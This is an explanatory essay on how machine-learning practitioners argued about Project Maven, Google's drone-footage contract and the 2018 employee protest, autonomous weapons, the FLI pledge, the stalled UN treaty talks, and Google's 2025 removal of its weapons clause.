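# Machine-learning practitioners on military AI: Project Maven, autonomous weapons and the r/MachineLearning debates

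## The forum, the drone contract and autonomous weapons

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage. In March 2018 the press reported that Google was helping with it. The news set off a long argument among machine-learning practitioners over whether to work on defence at all. Google employees protested, and the company published AI principles and let its contract run out. Over the same period, practitioners were arguing about weapons that would choose and attack people by themselves. Campaigners publicised this prospect with a short film, "Slaughterbots", and a pledge for researchers to sign.

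Two campaign organisations recur in this history. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the film and organised the pledge. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) started an open letter from academics asking Google to drop the Maven work.

### r/MachineLearning as a source

r/MachineLearning is a forum on Reddit, a website made up of user-run discussion boards, where researchers, engineers and students discuss papers and news. Independent descriptions of it are thin, but they agree on its character. Analytics India Magazine, recommending Reddit forums to follow in 2019, presented it as a place for research-minded enthusiasts. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities, puts its membership at about 3.1 million and its audience as data scientists and machine-learning engineers. A notice on the forum sends beginners and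 people seeking career advice elsewhere.

Professional researchers have used the forum. In 2016 the Google Brain team, one of Google's machine-learning research groups, answered questions there. In a blog post, *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA*, iamarchisha (2016) counted around 40 questions about the education needed for a career in the field, about 5% of the total, and reported that 78% of the team had doctorates. Academics who study the profession also look for subjects on Reddit. *Quality issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2022) describes a plan to recruit some of its interviewees from the site's machine-learning communities.

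None of that shows what the forum's members thought of Maven. This account is based on official documents, press reports, letters, interviews and surveys. It does not draw on the forum's own threads about military AI, and a search found no study of them. The sources used here therefore do not show who argued what in those threads or which side prevailed.

Even a complete reading of the threads would be weak evidence of what the profession thought, because threads include only people who choose to write, and on Reddit a small minority does much of the writing. *Drifts and Shifts* (2019) analysed 944 of the site's busier forums from June to December 2018, with more than 315 million comments from over 7 million users, and found that most users wrote little while a few wrote a great deal. Posting was less concentrated on r/ChatGPT, a forum about OpenAI's chatbot, where no small group dominated.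 *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted there, with a median of one post each, and only 32 of them had posted more than fifty times. But the number of posts did not grow with the number of subscribers, which suggests that most newcomers only read the forum.

A forum thread about a Pentagon contract names its subject in the title, so it draws people who already have a view. A survey can reduce this bias by withholding its specific topic from the invitation. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of whether people believe AI could have experiences, researchers emailed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and told them only that the survey was about AI. Those with strong feelings about machine consciousness therefore had no special reason to open the email. Only 6.2% of those invited, or 582 researchers, responded,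 and they may well differ from those who did not, but the survey team at least knew whom it had invited.

The survey's 582 respondents were 6.2% of those invited, which implies roughly 9,400 invitations. r/MachineLearning now has more than 300 times as many members, so most of them cannot be publishing researchers. Because Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, readers usually cannot tell a Google engineer from a first-year student.

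Votes do not solve the problem. Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and the site tends to show popular ones first, so a comment that gets upvotes early is seen by more people and can collect more. It is also often unclear what a vote endorses. In 2020 a Reddit post listing eight "toxicity problems" in machine learning drew about 3,300 upvotes and nearly 600 comments in a week, according to Synced's *Viral Post Highlights ‘Toxicity Problems’ in the Machine Learning Community* (2020). The complaints ranged from peer review to the backlash against Facebook's chief AI scientist in a dispute about racial bias, and an upvote could have meant agreement with all eight or with only one. Results also depend on the website. *Tweeting AI* (2017) found Reddit users more optimistic about AI than Twitter users, so someone judging the field's mood from one site would have reached a different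 conclusion from someone using the other.

### How Maven worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017, officially calling it the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work gave the team the narrow first task of automating, or at least speeding up, the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to use object detection (software that locates and labels things such as vehicles or people in an image), classification and alerts.

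Drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and most of the data was never viewed. Allen (2017), a security analyst, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide.

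Software that could take over the counting had to learn from images that people had labelled by hand. They labelled more than 150,000 for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because a truck looks different when the altitude, angle or resolution changes, or when the scene is crowded, and a system trained on only one sort of view will do badly on the rest. Drew Cukor, the Marine Corps colonel who led the team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

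Engineers then trained a neural network, a program with a large number of adjustable values, on the labelled images. The network predicts what an image contains, and an algorithm measures how far the prediction is from the human label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can mark objects such as vehicles in unlabelled footage and attach a confidence score to each. An analyst then decides what each flagged object is and whether it matters. Cukor wanted one analyst to do two or perhaps three times as much work as before.

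The team gave early versions to analysts and revised them in response to complaints, which is routine in commercial software but unusual in defence procurement. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting real missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding.

The software's performance is harder to establish. A Google engineer, Reza Ghanadan, described several cases in which the model detected, with more than 90% confidence, vehicles that expert labellers had missed. The remark appears in *Project Maven*, a Harvard student essay by a former US Army officer who had selected targets from drone footage. These cases are encouraging, but they do not show how often the model raised false alarms or missed things that a person would have seen.

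### Google's part

Cukor had said that the department could assemble such a system only with commercial partners. Google became one of them in September 2017. Its contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Northern Virginia. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) pointed out that this hid Google's role from the public. The term was 18 months, ending in March 2019. Google executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept later reported. Allen had put the cost of all of Project Maven at about $70 million, so Google must have expected a much larger programme.

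In the week before the press reported Google's role in Project Maven, somebody shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and staff discussed it widely. Conger and Cameron (2018) broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo on 6 March 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google confirmed its involvement to *Fortune* the same day, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*.

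A Google spokesperson said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept described the purpose as helping analysts "to better target bombing strikes". Flagging images for human review is compatible with that purpose, since an analyst who reviews an image can pass it on to people planning a strike. The claim that the uses are non-offensive is much harder to reconcile with it. The military, rather than Google, would decide what to do with the results.

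In 2018 practitioners were arguing about a pilot project for one kind of video. The programme long outlasted Google's part in it and has grown far larger. More than 100,000 personnel now use its descendant, the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said the same month that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

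### Where Maven differed from an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human deciding on each attack. The definition includes even a crude machine that does this, but excludes an armed drone whose remote crew chooses the target and fires the missile, however much software the drone carries.

As officials described it, Maven fell well short of an autonomous weapon. It put a marked image on an analyst's screen. Work's memo does not connect the software to the release of a weapon, and Breaking Defense (2017) wrote when the programme began that this was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*, Hsu judged that Maven's goals were not directly tied to autonomous weapons.

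People also reviewed detections before a strike. According to the former Army officer's essay, the drone sends its video to a command centre, where trained personnel try to tell friend from foe. A proposed target then passes through several layers of approval, often over 24 to 36 hours. The personnel might have to judge from grainy footage, shot from five kilometres away, whether a man is carrying a rifle or a herder's staff. The former officer also expects the military to use machine learning to shorten this process over the following decade or so, which would leave humans in charge but give them less time to catch a mistake.

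Maven differed from autonomous weapons, but it could still contribute to killing. AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake, and Allen agreed that the stakes are fairly low when software only counts cars. He added that the military can use the same footage to determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities, which may make that person open to direct attack. Accounts differ on how closely Maven was involved in killing during its first months. The Intercept wrote that analysts had used it for drone strikes against ISIS, whereas Allen wrote only of "real drone missions", which could mean surveillance alone.

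People argued over Maven and autonomous weapons together largely because the same detection software can serve both. Object detection also has civilian uses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, have built a system that spots wildlife and poachers in thermal video taken by drones at night. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hsu that the technology behind automated reconnaissance could also power an autonomous weapon if combined with a vision-guided missile. In Maven, the network's output, such as the label and location of a vehicle, goes to a screen. If it went to a missile's guidance system instead, no analyst would have to look at it.

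The step is probably harder than that suggests. Maven could tolerate a fair number of errors because an analyst would see each detection before anyone acted on it, and a weapon without that check would need far more reliable software. Allen warned that image changes too small for the human eye to notice can reliably fool computer vision systems, a weakness that matters much more when nobody checks the detections. But a practitioner who makes a detector more reliable for analysts is also working towards the reliability a weapon would need, and has little say over where the improvement is used.

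Opponents of autonomous weapons could also differ over Maven. Russell opposed such weapons but thought that reconnaissance, logistical planning and missile defence could be ethical uses of military AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, opposed them too, and also called it a serious mistake for Google to take military contracts. Russell thought that a treaty banning autonomous weapons might have spared Google the dispute, because the company's researchers could then work on defence "without worrying that the AI would be used to kill people". This seems too hopeful, since such a ban would not cover a strike that a human officer orders after Maven has flagged a truck. The protesting employees had warned in their letter about this kind of help with drone strikes.

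## The arguments for and against doing the work

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven technology would not "operate or fly drones" and "will not be used to launch weapons". This failed to reassure the employees, who then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The dispute was about the difference between what an engineer builds and what a customer does with it, as are most arguments about military AI.

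### Is flagging images "non-offensive"?

The employees conceded in their letter that Greene had ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications". But they argued that Google was building the software for the military, which could easily use it to help with those same tasks once Google delivered it. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter.

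Greene also played down Google's contribution. As The Next Web (2018) summarised it, the company was only helping the military configure TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. If that were all, a refusal would have changed little, since anyone can download TensorFlow. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that, judging by the employees' letter, Google seemed to be supplying engineers and expertise as well. EFF's reading of the public record was that human review of the flags would sometimes lead to a missile strike.

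How much human review matters depends partly on how often the software is wrong. In a hypothetical case, drone footage contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

The detector still helps the analyst, who has 585 objects to check instead of 10,000. But the analyst must reject more than five flags in every six, and never sees the ten targets the detector missed. If the analyst approves all 90 real targets and lets through one false flag in ten, about 50 of the 140 approved objects will be mistakes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct, so a test on footage full of targets could make its flags seem much more reliable than they would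 be over a village where targets are rare.

On these numbers, Google's defence has some merit because the analyst does most of the deciding, but it gets weaker as the software improves. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, signed by academics, predicted that commanders who came to trust the algorithms would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control, but increasingly means that a person presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

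The employees' reply looks stronger now than it did in 2018. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026) relayed BBC interviews with staff of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google's newest Pentagon contract allows any lawful government use of its models, including classified military work. It rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where "appropriate" human oversight is missing. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI. If so, nobody at Google can credibly repeat Greene's assurance. That would defeat the claim that the work is non-offensive, but not the view that some offensive work is justified.

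### Would better recognition spare civilians?

A practitioner could accept that Maven would help with strikes and want to work on it for that reason, hoping that better recognition would reduce bystander deaths. The American and British delegations made a similar case for autonomous weapons at United Nations talks, saying that automated target identification could reduce the risk to civilians. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell called this perhaps the most serious argument for such weapons. An official US summary quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* makes the same claim about military AI in general.

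The argument is attractive because a more accurate detector would put fewer innocent people at risk, given the same footage and reviewers. If engineers cut the hypothetical detector's false-flag rate from 5% to 1%, false flags would fall from 495 to 99, and nearly half of all flags would be correct.

Russell objects that the argument assumes armed forces would use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones, but the footage and the targets may change. If more parties used these weapons, more often and in less clear-cut settings, civilian deaths could rise. If the improved detector were so useful that the military ran it on ten times as much footage, with the same mix of objects, it would raise 990 false flags, twice as many as the worse detector did on the original footage.

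A second difficulty is that the training labels may be wrong. In *Project Maven, ML, Drones, the Military and Google*, a 2018 discussion among practitioners on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning, the first poster imagined a system trained on footage that drone crews had used to target "bad actors", and asked how many of those people really were bad actors. A network trained on such footage would learn the crews' mistakes, and a test using the same kind of labels would count those mistakes as correct. In ICRAC's letter, academics made a related point about "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because of patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. Critics of these strikes had objected that analysts treated adult men in general as militants. Even a perfect detector of adult men would not correct that. Better recognition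 can stop someone from mistaking a farm truck for a military one, but it cannot determine who is a legitimate target.

In a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make war more likely even if they caused no more civilian casualties than ordinary forces. Losing soldiers is politically damaging, which restrains governments. A strong country that could send machines would face less opposition at home to invading a weak one, and the weak country might turn to terrorism or assassination because it could not inflict casualties in battle. Evenly matched powers would enter small clashes more readily, and some of these would escalate. War crimes would also be easier to hide with fewer people on the battlefield. They argue that better machine learning would not solve this, because more capable weapons make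 it even easier to go to war.

Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, gave a good reply to part of this on the Effective Altruism Forum after more than 100 experts called for a UN ban in August 2017. Bogosian pointed out that the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics, and that a ban on autonomy would leave remotely controlled vehicles, which also keep soldiers out of danger. Bogosian had also tried to model the trade-off, assuming that half of those who die in war are civilians. In the model, robots increased total deaths only if governments put the difference between losing people and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the whole cost of a war.

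Replacing soldiers with machines could make each war less deadly but wars more frequent, so its effect on total deaths is uncertain. If half of a war's dead are soldiers, replacing every soldier on both sides with machines would halve the deaths per war, and total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. But in the invasions that worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues, only one side has the machines. Bogosian also expected robots to do worse in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence, and Maven began in a foreign intervention.

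### Someone else will build it

Even people who expect the work to do harm may think refusing is futile. The Google employees had heard that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but answered that this made the contract no less risky for Google, whose history, motto ("don't be evil") and billions of users set it apart. That is a sound reason for a company to guard its reputation, but it does not show that refusing would change anything for the people under the drones. By 2026 the futility argument was harder to answer because, 王 reported, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection had all signed contracts similar to Google's.

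A refusal can still delay a project or make it more expensive, especially if few people have the skills. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that the skills are scarce. Much of the software comes from civilian work on self-driving cars and computer vision, and the hardware can be modest. The computer aboard the V-Bat, a drone capable of autonomous swarming, performs about 100 trillion operations a second, while the US threshold for restricting chip exports was 48 times as high. They conclude that restricting AI research would damage the field without stopping the weapons from spreading, and that protecting military data and trained models would be more feasible.

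One person's refusal is therefore unlikely to stop a weapon. An agreement among governments might, and Russell thought chemical weapons showed how. He told Crowder (2017) that they are easy to make and the recipes are on the web, yet under the Chemical Weapons Convention nobody mass-produces them. The fast.ai post also cited the norms on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a model.

### "Slaughterbots" and the case for a ban

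Russell had struggled to make officials understand this argument. One senior Defense Department official said in earnest that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had been warning about a different danger, and he decided to show it in a film.

"Slaughterbots", a film of just under eight minutes funded by FLI, premiered at UN arms talks in Geneva in November 2017. A fictional arms executive demonstrates a tiny drone on stage that recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and blows a hole in a dummy's head. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. The drones are computer-generated, but Russell appears at the end to say that the technologies already exist and ask viewers to help stop the weapons.

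The film's main claim is that if drones choose their own victims, a group with enough of them could kill thousands of people at once. Doing this with remotely piloted drones would take thousands of pilots, because each drone needs its own. Russell therefore calls the autonomous drones scalable weapons of mass destruction, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce them in less than two years. He thought 90% reliability would be enough, or even 50%. The false positives that trouble a careful analyst would hardly matter to an attacker willing to kill the wrong people.

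Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) who had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was unconvinced. In a critique for IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called the film good propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but rejected four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) lists:

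- governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre suggested that chicken wire might stop the drones in the film. He added that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons regardless of any treaty.

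Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still thought it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and argued that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would not work. Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a swarm; a Navy laser could shoot down one drone at a time. Scharre concluded in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will respond.

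On terrorism, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Russell accepted that small groups would find it easier to make such weapons over time, but thought that anyone with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand. The ban was meant to stop factories from making tens of thousands. Scharre's point about hobby drones doesn't challenge that purpose, but the doubt about whether governments would ever order that many does. The film assumes they would and offers no evidence.

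Choussat (2026) argues that battlefield drones still need people to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, and that drones for indiscriminate killing are easier to design because they don't have to make that distinction. A sceptic in the LessWrong forum discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* objected that anyone who wants to kill civilians at random has cheaper ways to do it than drones at $500 each. This is a fair answer to fears about lone terrorists, but a weaker one to fears about a state that can manufacture drones in a factory.

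### Do democracies need the work?

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, drew the opposite lesson from "Slaughterbots", arguing in Mind Matters that the answer to a new weapon is newer technology and that treaties are "only of use among the honorable". In 1988 he had taken a US Navy grant for research related to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, while many colleagues refused on principle. He believes the programme helped bring down the Soviet Union and that his colleagues' good intentions would have prolonged the Cold War.

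Historians dispute how much the initiative contributed, so it is a weak example. The general point, that a country that gives up a useful weapon depends on its rivals' restraint, is stronger. Some critics of autonomous weapons accept a version of it. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists owe some help to the people who risk their lives defending them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary if an aggressive power built ones that nothing else could counter, though they consider that outcome far from certain.

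A democracy's need for defence does not oblige a particular company to accept a particular contract. The academics who signed ICRAC's letter objected that Google, which holds personal data from people across the globe, was allying itself with one country's military. Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, argued that a company can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from President Trump. In 2018 EFF proposed that companies and workers ask, before starting a project, whether the military would promise not to use the AI for autonomous offensive weapons and whether an independent board could veto parts of the project.

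### Who answers for foreseeable uses?

The Google employees wrote that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. This claim is easier to accept when the customer is known, as with Maven, than when a researcher publishes a general method and never meets the people who use it.

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and popular object detection algorithm. In February 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, announced that authors would have to discuss the possible social consequences of their work. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked on Twitter for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for such reasons. Redmon replied that he had given up computer vision research, though he enjoyed it, because the military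 applications and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore".

Grosse argued that predicting AI's effects on society takes expertise, and that specialists should do it rather than the researchers who write papers. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" to say that researchers don't need to think about these effects because it is hard and others can do it for them.

Grosse is right that nobody could have forecast all the uses of YOLO or weighed the good against the bad. But it takes no special expertise to foresee that armies will want a fast object detector. The difficulty of forecasting is also a much weaker excuse for an engineer on Maven, who knew who the customer was and what the footage showed.

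Redmon returned to the subject in April 2026, in the first keynote at AI for Peace, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) described the talk as a summary of thinking and investigation since leaving AI research, and did not claim that it was original. By then Redmon was working on computer vision again, on models for environmental and humanitarian groups at the research institute Ai2. In 2020 others had suggested a similar course, such as working only on medical images. Researchers who choose a beneficial application direct their own effort toward it, though others can still borrow their methods.

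At the same workshop, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, used the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject" to describe indirect responsibility. An implicated subject contributes to or benefits from an unjust system without having started it or controlling it. They argue that AI researchers fit this description because the field has taken military money since the 1960s, and because large technology companies both shape its research and work with armed forces. Researchers gain grants, salaries and status from these ties.

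They argue that scientists cannot avoid contributing to military aims by sticking to "basic research". They cite a study of US Defense Department calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label gives scientists moral cover while they serve those aims. For instance, one goal of some calls for basic research was to train students "for the defense workforce".

The idea is meant to prompt action rather than guilt. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise researchers to avoid military funding where they can and to organise with others, but recognise that a foreign student risks more than a tenured professor. The idea's weakness is that if nearly everyone in AI is implicated, the word alone cannot distinguish an engineer who tunes a detector for drone footage from a student who improves one for bird photographs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask for less. They would let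 universities keep military funding but want them to scrutinise it at least as closely as industry funding.

The breadth does match how some researchers feel. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), researchers worry that improving AI "would require complicity", and recall that discussions of computer vision around them focused on benefits and overlooked military uses. *AI for Peace*, an outline by Garcia, Impett and colleagues for a later NeurIPS workshop, notes that militaries may adapt research without the researchers' knowledge or consent. People are hardly responsible for a use they had no way of knowing about, but widespread press coverage makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

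Bogosian defended autonomous weapons by comparing them to artillery. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew shoots, but no single person weighs the morality of the killing. When innocent people die, blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were faulty. If an autonomous weapon went wrong, Bogosian reasoned, blame would pass in the same way to the engineer or programmer. This counters the complaint that nobody would be responsible, and it also gives engineers a strong reason to care what they build.

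### Staying or leaving

Kevin Zakka, a Stanford master's student and former Google Brain intern, thought Redmon could have done more by staying in computer vision and using his respected name to raise awareness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a more specific case for involvement. It argues that AI researchers should lead the technical side of arms control, working with military leaders and diplomats. This work needs people who understand the systems, and they would be hard to find if every expert refused any contact with the military.

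The argument is weaker for employees who hope to change their own company's contracts. In 2026, Turner opposed Google's Pentagon deal from inside the company, lobbying the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposing a framework, but Google signed the deal without ever evaluating the framework. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind that October over current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

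These accounts come from people who left, so they probably under-represent people who quietly won concessions. The Maven protest shows that insiders can sometimes win, but they protested publicly and in large numbers. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues at Google feared retaliation if they spoke out, while Google said that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against reprisals. Liguori spoke out in the week of resigning, despite a contract that, by Liguori's account, in principle forbids criticizing Google for life.

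## Letters, resignations and company promises

The Maven protest won concessions from Google within three months of the first press report. They fell short of what the employees had asked for, and by 2026 Google had withdrawn the most important one.

### The 2018 protest

In their letter to Sundar Pichai, employees demanded that Google cancel Project Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces both demands under the date 4 April.

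People kept signing for weeks, so the totals depend on the date. In May, Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures, and on 16 May Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) reported more than 4,000. The "over 4000" in the Resource Centre's headline probably also dates from May, despite the April date beneath it.

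About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One told reporters that they could no longer recommend the company to anyone else and saw no reason to stay after that. Some later accounts wrongly describe the resignations as a walkout. The Intercept's 1 June summary of the protest mentioned resignations and two open letters but no walkout. The confusion may come from wording like that in The Week, a British magazine, which wrote that about a dozen staff had "walked out", meaning that they had quit.

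ICRAC released the academics' letter on the day Gizmodo reported the resignations. More than 90 people had signed it by then, according to an extract from the article posted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. By 1 June more than 700 had signed. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who helped write it, had testified about autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Lilly Irani, who also helped write it, was a professor who had once worked at Google. The academics went further than the employees by asking Google to support a treaty against autonomous weapons and to keep the personal data it collects out of military work.

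At first none of this seemed to have much effect. In May Google was still defending the Maven contract, and observers considered it a leading contender for another large Pentagon contract. Then, on Friday 1 June, Diane Greene told a staff meeting of the cloud division that Google would not renew Maven. Some employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but the work would continue for another nine months, until the contract ran out in March 2019. Google did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

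It is unclear how much of this the protest caused. The day before, The Intercept had reported that Google hoped for much more revenue from Maven. Bad press may have influenced executives as much as the petition did, though employees had caused much of that press.

### What the AI principles ruled out

Google answered the second demand on 7 June by publishing its AI principles. A section called "Applications we will not pursue", which Turner quotes, ruled out AI for any weapon whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

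The words "principal" and "directly" left the clause open to interpretation. It clearly covered software that steers a missile into a person. It was much less clear whether it covered Maven, since a defender of the contract could argue that the detector's principal purpose was to save analysts time, and that any injury came later, after other people had made their own decisions. The wording did not stop Google from selling translation, logistics, cyber defence or cloud storage to an army. The employees had asked for a ban on all "warfare technology", including work by contractors, but Google adopted a narrower clause and kept the power to interpret it.

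The principles still had some effect. Turner credits them with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google may have had other reasons, but the size of the contract suggests that it took its promise seriously.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

A company that rewrites its principles cannot also rewrite the promises its employees have made as individuals. On 18 July 2018, at an international AI conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge that both organisations and individuals could sign. It reported signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations in 36 countries, and from 2,400 individuals in 90 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

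In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, signers say that people should never hand a machine the decision to kill, and they call on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until such laws exist, they promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed personally. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a number of Google software engineers and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, also signed as individuals. Google itself is not on the list of organisations. The list includes an architects' firm and the Sisters of St. Francis, so its length is a poor guide to opinion among practitioners.

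The pledge describes the weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". A signer could have worked on Maven without breaking the pledge, because an analyst came between the software and any strike, but could not write targeting code for a drone that attacks by itself, or sell such a drone. The pledge doesn't make clear whether "support" covers an engineer who improves a general-purpose model for a company that supplies armed forces, or only people who knowingly help with a weapon.

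No one checks whether signers keep the pledge or penalises them for breaking it. It also doesn't bind people who decline to sign, who are the most likely to build the weapons. A treaty binds a whole state, which can then pass laws restricting its arms makers whether or not they agree. A treaty can also provide for inspections and give other governments grounds to respond to a breach. States sometimes break treaties or withdraw from them, but they usually face some diplomatic consequences.

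### Where the treaty talks stand

The pledge names 30 countries that had endorsed a ban by 2018. By November 2026 more than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. They have been pursuing it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

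Diplomats had spent three years preparing. The UN General Assembly had urged the parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of the review conference that followed in Geneva that November, describes the report as heavily watered down.

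Early in the conference week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that by Friday evening the talks had overrun and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and ninety minutes later they were gone. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

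Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, and thinks states that want real rules will now have to look outside the CCW. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. The 2018 pledge was meant to be a stopgap until governments acted, and eight years later its signers have nothing stronger to rely on.

### Google removes the weapons clause

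On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. They had lasted six years and eight months. Hassabis, by then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. This was the second such promise to lapse. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its AI for military purposes.

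According to Turner, Hassabis justified the change by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Instead of keeping its list of forbidden uses, Google would judge whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". 王 notes that the current principles also refer to human oversight, international law and human rights.

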